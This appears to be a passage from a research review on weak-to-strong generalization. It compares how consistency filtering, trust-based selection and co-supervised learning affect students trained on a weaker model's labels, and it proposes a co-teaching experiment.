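In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show how filtering weak labels by the supervisor's consistency causes this loss of hard questions. Their supervisor answers each mathematics problem ten times, and they keep the problem if the most common answer reaches a set share of the ten. As this threshold rises, the remaining answers are more often correct, but the problems are easier. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

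The table gives the student's PGR at different thresholds. GSM8K is the easier dataset. The Llama 3 supervisor has 8 billion parameters and its student has 70 billion, while the DeepSeek supervisor has 7 billion and its student has 67 billion.

| Share of the ten answers that must agree | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
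| 30% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.70 | not reported |

Filtering improved results greatly up to a point and then made them worse. The best threshold was 70% in three cases and 30% in the fourth, where the supervisor was weakest. Many of the smaller differences are unreliable because the MATH test has 500 problems, which gives a single accuracy a sampling error of about two percentage points, or about 0.2 in PGR for the Llama 3 pair. The drop at the strictest threshold, from 34.4% of problems solved to 22.6%, is much larger than this error.

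Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of difficult and varied problems. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer problems, and they don't report keeping the training set the same size. The DeepSeek supervisor solved only 11.4% of the MATH test problems, so it would seldom have given the same answer nine times out of ten. A shortage of data could explain much of the decline in the DeepSeek column.

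Shi and colleagues try to remedy this by returning the discarded problems to the training set with better answers. The student trained on the filtered data answers each discarded problem several times, and the problem returns if those answers are consistent enough. A fresh copy of the student then trains on the filtered data and the returned problems. On GSM8K, this raised the Llama 3 student's accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%, or about 16 more problems out of 1,319. On MATH, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, or four more problems. Neither gain is secure, because they chose the best of several thresholds. Returning the discarded problems without checking for consistency gave no improvement and usually lowered accuracy.

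Like DivideMix, this procedure keeps the inputs whose labels it rejects and replaces those labels. However, it uses the supervisor's consistency, not the student's loss, to decide which labels to reject.

### When easier questions help

Trust functions also favour easier questions, yet students trained on the questions they select do very well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues investigated this in chess, where every puzzle has a difficulty rating. In one comparison, they chose random puzzles that matched the trusted ones in difficulty, and the share of correct labels was about as low as under purely random selection. In another, they kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions.

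| Puzzles and labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trusted, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Trusted, true labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random, true labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles accounted for most of the smallest student's gain (2.7 of 3.3 points) and about a third of the next student's. They slightly lowered the accuracy of the two larger students. This is consistent with the results of Shi and colleagues, whose students had about 70 billion parameters, and of Burns and colleagues, who found that harder questions helped a student until they exceeded its capacity. All three results suggest that a more capable student loses more when filtering removes hard questions.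 That would be a problem for weak-to-strong training, which is meant for students far more capable than their supervisors.

The studies differ too much to establish this. One concerns chess and another mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave every method the same amount of data, while Shi and colleagues let purity, difficulty, topic and possibly quantity change together. The trusted chess puzzles were easier than average but still varied in difficulty, whereas the strictest thresholds in mathematics may have left almost only easy problems.

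In the last two rows of the table, every label is the official solution, so only the choice of puzzles differs. The trusted puzzles were better for the smallest and largest students and slightly worse for the two in between. The largest student gained 3.7 points from them, although easier puzzles had not helped it in the other comparison. The trust function must therefore select for something other than correctness and low difficulty. Uzunoğlu and colleagues find that the selected puzzles update the student in more similar directions, which may make learning more efficient. They also find that a chess engine rates some moves marked as wrong above the official solution, which would explain why replacing those moves slightly reduced accuracy.

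These results concern questions that are hard for the supervisor. Small-loss selection would keep correct labels on such questions if they were easy for the student, but it would discard correct labels where the student is mistaken. None of these experiments measures how much harm this does.

### A test of co-teaching on weak labels

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) comes closest to testing co-teaching in this setting. Its supervisors use AlexNet, an early image network, and its student uses DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained one. Liu and Alahi train up to eight supervisors, each specializing in some of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each image, the current student picks the supervisor whose answer is closest to its own.

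The method then keeps a specialist's label only if it roughly agrees with the prediction of a student trained on that specialist's labels, and if that student roughly agrees with the general student. The agreement rule is loose and looks at the top three classes. Multiple supervisors and filtering together improved PGR by more than 15 percentage points over a single supervisor, and filtering helped in every setting tested.

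This is encouraging for selection by the student's predictions, but requiring agreement within the top three classes would exclude nothing in a two-class task. Liu and Alahi chose not to use the small-loss criterion. They argue that it needs a known noise rate, which usually comes from experts relabelling part of the data, and that nobody may be knowledgeable enough to relabel data for a superhuman model. This objection is reasonable for the final application, but researchers can still test the criterion in experiments where the true labels exist.

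None of the weak-to-strong studies above trains two students that choose examples for each other, uses JoCoR's joint loss, or fits DivideMix's mixture model to the student's losses. A limited literature search found no direct test of co-teaching on labels from a weaker model, though one may exist. Han and colleagues listed other kinds of weak supervision, such as learning from positive and unlabelled examples, as future work.

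Researchers could run the missing experiment in the standard weak-to-strong setup, using true labels only for measurement. They would record the student's loss on every hard weak label before finetuning and again just before each update in the first epoch. They could then see how well the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones and how long the separation lasts. They would also train several copies of the student on different selections from the same data, using the same number of examples in every run except those on all the inputs.

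| Training data | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| All weak labels | The result of ordinary finetuning |
| A random subset | The cost of having less data |
| Lowest-loss labels, one student | The value of the loss as a signal |
| Lowest-loss labels, chosen by a second student | The value of co-teaching's exchange |
| Lowest joint loss, with and without the agreement term | The value of JoCoR's two parts |
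| Low-loss labels, plus the students' guesses for the rest | The value of reusing rejected inputs |
| Only correct labels | The most that perfect purity could achieve |
| Only correct labels, with the original mix of difficulty | The cost of losing hard questions |

The run with only correct labels should come first because it takes little compute and could settle whether filtering can help. If it does no better than the run on the random subset, the fourth premise fails for that task, and no filter that works by raising purity can be expected to help.

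Because averaging two models can improve accuracy by itself, the researchers should average two students in every condition or in none. They should run the exchange twice, once with two students from the same checkpoint that see the data in different orders, and once with students from different model families. The share of wrong labels that both students keep would show how independent their mistakes are. Repeating the experiments with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate would show whether any failure comes from errors that the students can predict.

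Reward modelling deserves particular attention, because ordinary finetuning recovered so little of the gap there. Two reward models could select comparisons for each other. Each gives a score to both replies, and its loss on a weak label is

−ln σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the model scores the supervisor's preferred reply 1.5 points higher, the loss is 0.20. If it scores that reply 1.5 points lower, the loss is 1.70. In each batch, each model would pass the comparisons with the lowest losses to the other, with a forget rate taken from the supervisor's error rate on held-out comparisons.

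To avoid the problem of unlimited submissions, the researchers would need to fix the forget rate, schedule and other settings using a few tasks, then score each method once on the remaining tasks. They would also need many tasks and several seeds, because the benefit of a second student may be small.
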